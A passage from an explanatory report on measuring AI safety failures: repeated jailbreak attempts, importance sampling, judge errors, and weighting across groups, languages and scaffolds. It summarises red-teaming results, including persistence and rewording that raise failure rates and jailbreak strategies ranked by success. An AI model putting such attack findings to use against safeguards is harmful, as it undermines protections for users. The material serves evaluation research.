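| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |

The plug-in calculation gives 49 as the number of attempts per query needed for 99% of queries to fail at least once, while the Beta distribution gives about 370,000. The share of queries without a failure shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when the number of attempts, N, is large, so with α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share only by a factor of 2.5.

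*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the same pattern for both mathematics problems and harmful prompts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough problems have very low success rates. The average followed a power law for several frontier systems of the time on 159 harmful prompts. One smaller model, Llama 3 8B, had too few prompts with very low success rates for its average to do so.

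### The same query or a fresh one

In this example, a single-attempt score of 9.1% greatly understates the risk from 100 attempts, after which about 74% of queries have failed at least once. Putting the 9.1% into the formula for 100 attempts gives more than 99.9%, which is too high. Someone who has just learned that a single-attempt score is too low may well use that formula to correct it and end up with an overestimate.

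Feng and colleagues show that the plug-in value is correct when each attempt uses a new harmful query drawn at random, but not when every attempt uses the same query. In the first case, a refusal doesn't change the chance of failure on the next attempt, so the failure rate stays at 9.1%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 99.99%. If all 100 attempts use one randomly drawn query, the chance is 74%.

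The expected number of failures is about nine in both cases. With a single query, the failures are concentrated in fewer series of attempts, just as a few users had all the failures in the earlier example where each user had 50 conversations.

A company can therefore use the mean to estimate whether any of its customers' unrelated requests will produce a harmful answer, provided that the weights match real use. It needs the distribution to estimate how many forbidden subjects a persistent user could get answers on. Feng and colleagues also account for harmless prompts sent between harmful ones. If a user sends 1,000 prompts and only one in ten attempts the harmful query, the result is close to that for 100 attempts.

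### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts on every query is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. They combined three automated attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges into 12 set-ups, and made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful queries. From these they drew 100 attempts per query and estimated α and β. Their most accurate method starts from the share of queries that failed within n attempts and uses only α to extend it to N:

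predicted share = 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α.

For comparison, they calculated the observed failure rate p for each query, put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averaged the results. At 1,000 attempts, the estimates differed from the true share by an average of 12.04 percentage points with this simpler method and 1.66 with their own.

The simpler method applies the formula before averaging, as actuaries recommend, but its estimates were too low in 11 of the 12 set-ups and exact in the other. Measurement error caused the underestimates. A query with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts. The method then treats its rate as zero and predicts that it will never fail, although it has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Overestimates of the rate cannot make up for this, because the formula's result is already close to its maximum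 of 1. Measurement error makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones, and by Jensen's inequality extra spread lowers the average of a concave function.

An attack method with a higher mean success rate does not always succeed on more queries after many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted distributions for two attack methods have mean success rates of about 27% and 15%. From 15 attempts per query onwards, the method with the lower mean succeeded on more queries. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of queries, compared with 75.2% for the other method.

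The assumed Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 set-ups. In the other three, too many queries had rates near 0 or 1. The distribution also implies that every query fails eventually, since it gives no query a rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a fraction π of queries that never fail, so that the share of queries that have failed levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult, because a query with no failures in 10,000 attempts may have a rate of zero or of one in a million.

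### Measuring a rate too low to sample

Angell and colleagues estimate such low rates with *importance sampling*, an established technique for rare events. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, an ordinary sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no failures. The researchers instead sample answers from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

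The correction uses the probability of each answer, which a language model calculates as it writes. For every harmful answer from the copy, the evaluator divides the probability that the original model would give that exact answer by the probability that the copy would. The ratio is the answer's weight. Harmless answers count as zero. With k answers x₁ to x_k from the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)p(x_k)/q(x_k)],

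where p is the original model's probability, q is the copy's, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a fifth of the copy's answers are harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Among 500 answers, the evaluator can expect 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's failure rate of one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average because the copy gives an answer x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator of the weight.

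This works only if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by, for example, mixing some of the original's token probabilities into the copy's. The copy should also stay close to the original, because if its harmful answers are ones the original would hardly ever give, most weights are tiny and a few large ones dominate the estimate, making it unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore tried different settings on a tenth of the queries and kept the one that came closest to the ideal, a copy that gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original.

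For most queries, 1,000 answers from the copy gave about the same rate as 10,000 from the original. The technique also worked for invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, two failures that ordinary users may meet. Some estimates are far too low for ordinary sampling to check. For one query, Phi-4's estimated rate is five in a trillion. If that is right, a billion attempts would produce 0.005 failures on average, so the rate is effectively zero for most purposes.

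### Reworded and unseen queries

A model's failure rate is specific to the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' refusals. Failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one query, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording.

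New samples confirmed the effect, although picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates its size if the estimates are noisy. On 100 queries with 100 answers each, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% for the original wordings to 61% for the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%.

A user who rewords a request at every attempt is therefore closer to the case of fresh queries. If the wordings are random, this user is at least as likely to see a failure as one who repeats a single random wording, because a user who rewords doesn't make every attempt with a wording that almost never produces a failure. A test that repeats fixed wordings can underestimate this likelihood.

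Angell and colleagues also use the measured rates to predict how bad the worst of n unseen queries will be. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose failure rate is τ or less. A new query from the same source stays within τ with probability F(τ), and n independent ones all do so with probability F(τ)^n. The chance that at least one exceeds τ is therefore

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of queries have a failure rate above 10%, the chance of meeting at least one of them is 63% among 100 new queries and 99.3% among 500. The mean failure rate alone barely narrows down this chance. With a mean of 1%, the share of queries above 10% could be anywhere from zero to nearly a tenth, so the chance of meeting one among 100 new queries could be anywhere from zero to more than 99.9%.

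Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, and the formula predicted the worst rates in the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Queries on new subjects would be a harder test.

The formula also gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest rate in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by extending the top of the distribution. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to shrink the logarithm of the highest failure rate by a constant factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure rate above 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1%, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about −1.7 for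 one in 100,000, giving failure rates of about 0.6% and 2%.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest rates in each test and tried it on Claude models, with computer-generated queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Even together, the mean and standard deviation of all the rates (on a transformed scale) were a poor guide to extreme queries, giving forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

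They also forecast the chance that at least one of n different queries, with one answer each, produces the behaviour. Because the queries are fresh, the true mean failure rate would be enough for this forecast, but a small test may not reveal it. Suppose the model fails half the time on one query in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. A test of 1,000 queries then has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones, in which case the measured mean is zero. In 100,000 uses, however, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

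Most of these experiments defined a failure as the model producing one specific harmful text, because the probability of that text takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment that used repeated sampling also gave useful forecasts. All of these experiments depend on the assumption that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

### What the judge counts as a failure

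The number of queries that ever fail also depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each without changing the wording. None of their three automated judges found a failure when there was only one answer per request. After 100 answers, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one failure for every request, a trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and a language model with detailed instructions found one for 50%. One author's informal reading gave about 42%. Some of the supposed failures were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

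Nguyen and colleagues point out that picking from many answers can amplify a judge's false alarms. If a judge independently flags each harmless answer with probability 1 in 10,000, this adds only 0.01 percentage points to an average failure rate. But if each query is answered 10,000 times, 63% of queries whose answers are all harmless will have at least one answer flagged.

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be badly wrong even if the judge seems almost perfect. The results for Olmo-3-7B are somewhat reassuring, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for that model. Its false alarms on Olmo-3-7B's answers must therefore be much rarer than one in 10,000, but they could still be more common for a model that phrases its refusals differently.

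Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared models on about 90 safety prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with many more. Models with similar scores in the short test had substantially different failure rates in the long one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which uses a similar design, found failures concentrated in a small set of unstable prompts that three answers would usually miss. Studies also define failure differently. Broadwater counts both gibberish and harmful answers as failures, so the rates do not convert directly into rates of harm. Broadwater also warns that answers from a live service may not be independent, for instance because they share server conditions. Every calculation with (1 − p)^N assumes independence.

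### Frontier models and agents

Most of these percentages come from small models that answer a single message without intermediate reasoning. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models because they lacked the budget. The mathematics applies to any model whose failure rates vary between queries, but the experiments do not show how high those rates are for today's leading models or how much they vary.

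In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Each agent attempted each of 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. They measured consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the temperature was zero wherever the researchers could set it.

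This score supplies information that a mean lacks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and never on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, which gives 0.36. Over five attempts, 20% of tasks fail at least once with the consistent agent and 67% with the other. (Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are, and the second agent would score 0.49 on average.)

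Researchers from the same group responded to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They argue that the difference matters in practice because a developer can fix an agent's failures on a fixed set of tasks, or keep the agent away from those tasks, but not if different tasks fail each time. They ask evaluators to report the variation between runs of each task and the worst outcomes as well as the average.

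Failing a task is often harmless, so Rabanser and colleagues measured safety separately. A language model read the records of the customer-service tasks, looked for violations such as wrong refunds or missing identity checks, and rated their severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the safety score, they multiplied the probability of a violation by the average severity of the violations that occurred, then subtracted the result from 1. The most recent models had markedly fewer violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

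Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a good average. But the safety score is itself an average, and on its scale the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. If a real catastrophe does thousands of times more harm, the score will not accurately reflect expected harm, however many times each task is run.

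Five runs are also too few to detect rare violations reliably. With 26 tasks, they give 130 attempts, and a violation that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of not appearing. Importance sampling might find it with fewer runs, but Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, which outside testers do not normally have for closed models such as GPT-5.5.

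## Experiments that compare user groups and deployment contexts

In the experiments with repeated prompts, failure rates differed greatly between queries. An evaluator can also sort uses by features that matter outside the test, such as the group a hateful request attacks, the language of the prompt, the user's circumstances or the software around the model.

An average over user groups or deployment contexts can give the wrong expected harm even if harm is proportional to the number of failures, so that Jensen's inequality plays no part. The test may contain the groups or contexts in the wrong proportions, or failures may do more harm where they are more common.

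### A test set with the wrong mix

In the two-group example with equal use, a tenth of users face a failure rate of 10% and the rest face none, so 1% of conversations fail. Suppose an evaluator takes half the test prompts from each group. The test measures each group's rate correctly but overrepresents the group that faces failures, so it gives an overall failure rate of 5%. That rate predicts 2,500 failures in 50,000 conversations instead of 500.

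Let eᵢ be the share of real use that comes from group i, wᵢ its share of the test set and pᵢ its failure rate. Then

test score − true mean = (w₁ − e₁)p₁ + (w₂ − e₂)p₂ + …

With two groups, the weights sum to one, so the error is (w₁ − e₁)(p₁ − p₂). In the example this is (0.5 − 0.1) × 10%, or four percentage points. The error is zero if the test has the right mix of groups or if both groups have the same rate. If too few of the prompts come from at-risk users, the error becomes negative. For example, if only 2% come from that group, the test gives 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate.

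An equal split can still be the better design. If 1,000 of 2,000 prompts come from the at-risk group, that group's rate can be measured to within about 1.9 percentage points. A test set that mirrors real use has only 200 prompts from that group, so the margin is about 4.2 points. Weighting the two groups' measured rates by their shares of real use gives the correct overall rate of 1%, but a reader who has only the 5% average cannot do this.

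### Hateful requests about different groups

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse hateful requests equally often for every group attacked. They built 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 groups, among them Black people, Muslims, women and disabled people. For each prompt, a language model combined a hateful statement from an existing collection with a fictional setting and one of four jailbreak strategies. Each group has almost exactly 2,000 prompts in each language where it appears.

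The researchers gave all the prompts to 14 models. Twelve were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three language models each classified all 615,454 responses as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 2,112 responses, the majority label matched human labels 90.5% of the time.

Brito and colleagues report that the defence rate, their term for the share of safe responses, differs by up to 42% between target groups within a single model. They must mean 42 percentage points, because they also report a larger relative difference. Qwen-3-32B's defence rate is 31% for requests about Black people and 7% for requests about people with mental disabilities, so the second rate is 77% lower than the first.

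The two kinds of request differ much less in failure rate than in defence rate. Qwen-3-32B fails on 69% of the first kind and 93% of the second, a ratio of 1.35, while its defence rates differ by a factor of more than four. Expected harm depends on failures, so a test with the wrong mix of the two kinds could misstate it by a factor of 1.35 at most.

In English, the average defence rate for Black people was about 12 points above the mean, and for disabled people it was about 8 points below. In Portuguese, the differences were in the same direction but about half as large or less. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the hateful statements they are based on differ between groups.

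The overall defence rate weights every group equally, but real attackers may not spread their requests equally. If all the requests targeted disabled people, the English average would overstate the defence rate by about 8 points. The relevant exposure is the number of hateful requests about a group, regardless of how many of its members use the model.

The mix of jailbreak strategies matters more than the mix of groups. In English, models resisted 39% of disguised requests (for example, in a rare language or a data format), 30% of requests for role-play and 23% of requests that led the model through a series of steps. They resisted only 7% of requests that presented the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. If the four strategies are weighted equally, the average failure rate is about 75%. If attackers find out which strategy works best and all switch to it, the failure rate of the same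 models rises to 93%.

Training can also change the rates. Brito and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of refusals that included no requests about Native Americans. The model's defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. They did not test harmless requests, so the model may also have begun to refuse some of those.

This study is relevant to the weighting error. It counts each response only as safe or unsafe, regardless of what the text contains or what an attacker might do with it, so the defence rate does not measure harm.

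### The mix of languages

Language is one case where companies could correct the weights in an average safety score, because they can count how often people use each language. This correction used to be essential. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), researchers in 2023 found that unsafe prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time after translation into languages with little training text.

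*MultiJail*, an older set of harmful prompts, had shown much higher rates of unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) includes a rerun of it on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 responses in ten languages. The gap has almost closed for leading models. For those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. A gap this small can still be a large ratio, since a rate of 1% produces five times as many failures per use as a rate of 0.2%.

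*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Among the other 12, the average drop was 0.03, and the largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.65 to 0.53. But English makes up a quarter of the larger set, so this comparison understates the gap between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash must average about 0.49 on the other three languages, which is 0.16 below its English score.

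Results for smaller models can come close to the two-group example. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The unsafe response rate over all 450 prompts is 7.8%. For a product with 90% of its conversations in English and the rest spread evenly over the other five languages, the same results imply a rate of 0.9%.

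These rates are rough because a small model labelled the responses and the English sample had only 75 prompts. A true English failure rate of up to about 4% could still produce no failures in a sample that size. If the English rate were 4%, the product's failure rate would be about 4.5%, five times the first estimate. When one group accounts for 90% of use, a small error in its rate matters more than the exact rates in the other groups.

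### Failures that do more harm where they are common

So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that a failure does 5 units of harm to an at-risk user and would do 1 unit to anyone else. A tenth of conversations involve an at-risk user, a tenth of those fail, and each failure does 5 units. Expected harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.05 units per conversation. (It is a coincidence that this looks like the 5% from the test with the equal split.)

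Someone who knows only the averages would multiply the mean failure rate, 0.01, by the mean severity over all users, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The product is 0.014, little more than a quarter of the correct figure. For 50,000 conversations, this gives 700 units of harm instead of 2,500.

To find the missing part, write each group's failure rate as p̄ + aᵢ and its severity as s̄ + bᵢ. Here p̄ and s̄ are the means, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the group's deviations from them. Expected harm per conversation is the sum over all groups of

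eᵢ(p̄ + aᵢ)(s̄ + bᵢ) = eᵢp̄s̄ + eᵢp̄bᵢ + eᵢs̄aᵢ + eᵢaᵢbᵢ.

The shares eᵢ add up to 1, so the first term adds up to p̄s̄. Deviations from a mean average out to zero, so the second and third terms disappear. This leaves

expected harm = p̄s̄ + (e₁a₁b₁ + e₂a₂b₂ + …).

The part in brackets is the *covariance* of failure rate and severity. It is positive if severity tends to be high where failures are common, and negative if severity tends to be low there.

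| | Share of use | Failure rate minus mean | Severity minus mean | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users | 0.1 | +0.09 | +3.6 | 0.0324 |
| Other users | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.4 | 0.0036 |

Adding the covariance, 0.036, to the product of the means, 0.014, gives the expected harm of 0.05. If the severities were reversed, with 1 unit for at-risk users and 5 for everyone else, expected harm would be 0.01. The product of the means would be 0.046, or 4.6 times the actual figure.

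An evaluator who knows only the standard deviations of the two quantities can still put a limit on the error, because a covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.03 for the failure rate and 1.2 for severity, so the limit is 0.036. The actual error equals this limit, as it always does when there are only two groups.

The same thing can happen with periodical payment orders. Suppose half of an insurer's claimants receive £50,000 a year for 50 years, and the other half, who have worse injuries, receive £150,000 a year for 10 years. Without discounting, the two kinds of claim cost £2.5 million and £1.5 million, an average of £2 million. Multiplying the mean payment of £100,000 by the mean lifetime of 30 years gives £3 million. Using the mean lifetime gave the correct undiscounted cost in the earlier example, where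 payments were equal, but it overstates the cost here because the larger payments go to the people with shorter lives.

Averaging severity over failures instead of over users fixes this error. In the two-group example, every failure happens to an at-risk user, so the average severity of a failure is 5, and 0.01 × 5 gives the correct 0.05. An insurer that calculates its average claim from the claims it has paid does this automatically, because each customer counts once per claim. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score for agents also avoids the error, because it uses the average severity of the violations that occurred. But this method does not correct for a test with the wrong mix of users. With the equal split, the test's failure rate is 5%, and 0.05 × 5 gives 0.25, five times the correct figure.

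### The same advice for different users

When people act on a model's advice, the severity of any resulting harm can depend on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 48 questions about health and personal finance, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without knowing anything about the user.

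People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then described imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. The researchers kept 72 of these profiles. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, rated the same answers once without a profile and once for a user with a given profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

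Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell to about 4 on health questions but hardly changed on financial ones. For users of low vulnerability, it was between 5 and 6. Kempermann and colleagues write the scores of 5 and 3 as 5/7 and 3/7, but these fractions are positions on a scale, not shares of safe answers. The two-point drop therefore can't be meaningfully converted into a percentage.

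Part of the drop may come from the judge's instructions. When rating an answer for a particular user, the judge could score it one point lower than the other rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had low vulnerability. This rule could account for up to half of the two-point drop. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, and they caution against relying on the exact size of the effect. They find it reassuring that the pattern appeared for all three models and both subjects, but a bias in the judge would also produce a consistent pattern, because the same judge rated all of them with the same instructions.

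Users often mention their circumstances. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question and had the models answer again. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that users said they were most likely to mention, because the two lists largely overlapped.

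These results mainly concern the covariance between the chance of a failure and the harm it causes. If advice counts as a failure when it is unsafe for the person who receives it, vulnerable users may face both a higher failure rate and worse consequences. Suppose following some financial advice has a 1% chance of costing £1,000 for 90% of users and a 5% chance of costing £10,000 for the other 10%. The expected loss is £59 per user, but multiplying the mean chance of 1.4% by the mean loss of £1,900 gives only £27.

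The experiment does not provide the numbers needed for such a calculation. The judge rated the likelihood and severity of harm separately, but the final score combines them with a rating of the answer's warnings and other safeguards. A two-point drop could therefore come from any of the three. The score is also a model's estimate of what might happen, since nobody in the experiment acted on the advice.

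The weights are also a problem, because each level of vulnerability has the same number of profiles and, as Kempermann and colleagues note, the profiles do not represent the actual population of users.

### The same model in different software

A product often wraps a model in a *scaffold*, which is software that calls the model one or more times to complete a task. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions from four safety tests to six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered in four configurations:

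- directly, with a single call;
- with a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools;
- with a critic, where a second call to the same model reviews the first answer;
- with map-reduce, where the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers.

This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them, mainly because 2,000 had come from the wrong version of Gemini.

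Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one additional failure for every 14 questions. Failures rose from 24.1% to 31.4% of answers, a relative increase of 30%. The other two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter.

The figure of one in 14 depends on how many questions each test contributes. The changes in the last column cover only questions with a valid response in both configurations.

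| What the test measures | Share of questions | Safe answers without a scaffold | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 31% | 90.8% | −8.3 points |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 31% | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| Refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones | 19% | 74.5% | +6.7 points |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 19% | 33.8% | +0.2 points |

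If all four tests counted equally, the drop would be 5.2 points, or one more failure in every 19 questions. For a product whose uses all resembled the refusal test, map-reduce would reduce failures. The study is therefore mainly evidence about the weighting error. The mix of subjects matters more than the choice of scaffold, since failure rates without a scaffold range from 9% on the bias test to 66% on the sycophancy test.

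The average over six models is also of little use to a company that deploys only one of them. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points, about one additional failure in six questions, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained almost a point each. On the sycophancy test, the average changed little, but Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras used Opus to build the software for the experiment, which might have favoured it. Without Opus, the average drop is 5.6 points.

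Some of the lost points come from the format of the tests. Three of the four are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The effect could be smaller or different in a product that doesn't use multiple-choice questions.

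### Which model is safer

In a smaller experiment with five models and multiple-choice questions, the models' rankings changed only partly between tests. GPT-5.2 came last on bias and first on sycophancy, but Opus came second on both, ahead of Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 each time. Gringras's claim in an earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that the rankings "reverse completely" depending on the test is therefore too strong for the current data.

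An overall ranking depends on how the tests are weighted even if only some of the models change places between tests. GPT-5.2 answered safely 90.0% of the time on the bias test and 57.1% on the sycophancy test, while Opus scored 95.8% and 42.1%. Opus has the higher combined score only if the bias test has more than about 72% of the weight. The question format can also change the order. When the models answered the sycophancy questions in their own words, Opus led with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%, although a different scoring method may explain part of the change.

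Gringras also estimated how far the differences between the models' average scores would persist with other tests and scaffolds of the same kind, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate was originally 0, but after corrections to the data it is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. This interval is too wide to show whether an average over these four tests is a good or a nearly useless guide to which model is safer.

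These scores also count all failures equally, however much harm they would do. The refusal test has 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 dangerous ones that it should refuse. With map-reduce, Llama 4 refused 83.2% of the dangerous requests instead of 94.4%, so it answered 14 more of them. If it also refused 14 fewer harmless requests, its score would be unchanged. But if refusing a harmless request does one unit of harm and answering a dangerous one does five, the two changes together would raise total harm by 56 units.

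## Statistical studies of what splitting an average can show

An evaluator who distrusts an average can publish a separate failure rate for every user group, language and deployment context. Readers could then apply their own exposure, severity and harm function to each rate. But each rate is then based on fewer prompts, and its error can be larger than the real differences between groups.

### Thirty prompts per group

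A group with a true failure rate of 10% has a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of showing no failures in 30 prompts. At a rate of 9.5% the chance is 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 prompts without a failure rule out only rates above 9.5%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure. Anthropic's test with 16 policy areas and seven languages has 112 combinations, so ruling out rates above 1% in every combination would take more than 33,000 prompts.

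The usual error bar hides the problem. For a measured rate r on n prompts, it is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), which shrinks to 0 ± 0 when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that these error bars are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible rates and updates it with the data. For no failures in 30 prompts, both give an upper end of about 11%. (This is higher than 9.5% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

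Small samples can also make groups look different when their true rates are the same. Suppose 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 3%, and each gets 30 prompts. On average, eight groups will have no failures, and the highest measured rate will be about 10%. A reader could easily conclude that the model is safe for eight groups and dangerous for one.

### Real gaps and biased samples

More data would remove these accidental gaps, but a real gap can mislead too. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill. They use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show what influences what, to describe how groups differ.

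In one of these graphs, called covariate shift, an arrow runs from a person's features to the outcome. A two-headed arrow between the features and the group stands for an unobserved cause that makes certain features more common in one group than in another. The group is connected to the outcome only through the features, so people with the same features have the same risk whatever their group.

Suppose 5% of patients with mild symptoms fall ill and 40% of those with severe symptoms do. A model that knows only the symptoms makes the fewest errors by predicting "no" for everyone. If a tenth of younger patients and half of older patients have severe symptoms, its error rates are 8.5% for the young and 22.5% for the old. No other model with the same information could do better for either group. A model with an error rate of 22.5% for both would look fairer only because it made needless errors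 on younger patients.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest an additional comparison that adjusts for the features. The evaluator reweights the whole population to match the older patients' mix of symptoms, then recalculates the error rate. Here that gives 22.5%, so symptoms explain the whole gap. In Californian census records, personal features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict public health insurance coverage.

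The adjusted comparison does not show that a model is good. A model that predicts illness for everyone is wrong for 95% of mild cases and 60% of severe ones in both age groups, so symptoms again explain the whole gap. If a chatbot fails older users more often because they ask harder questions, those users still receive the bad answers, so expected harm depends on the unadjusted rates. The adjusted rates help a developer find the cause.

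Both kinds of comparison can fail if the data are a biased selection. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of negative cases from both groups, but only half of the positive cases from one group and a quarter from the other. If a positive case is a harmful answer and both groups have a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rates would be 6.5% and 3.4%. Someone with only the selected data could not tell that the true rates are equal, or that both are higher than measured.

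A larger sample does not remove the bias caused by how the sample was selected. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then calculated averages as if the sample were random. The bias stayed about the same as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A company that reviews mainly the conversations users complain about has this kind of sample. Kawano and colleagues recommend sampling with known probabilities, which an evaluator can correct for.

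### Variation between questions and within them

Even with a random sample, an average can describe different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, publication AI 800-3 of the US standards agency NIST) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included. A company that wants to predict harm in use normally needs the generalised figure.

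The two have different margins of error. Let B be the variance of the failure rate between questions, and W the average variance within a question, from one run to the next. With Q questions and r runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

W/(Qr) for the same questions, and B/Q + W/(Qr) for all similar questions.

Extra runs reduce only the term with W. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a mean failure rate of 10%, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.03. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

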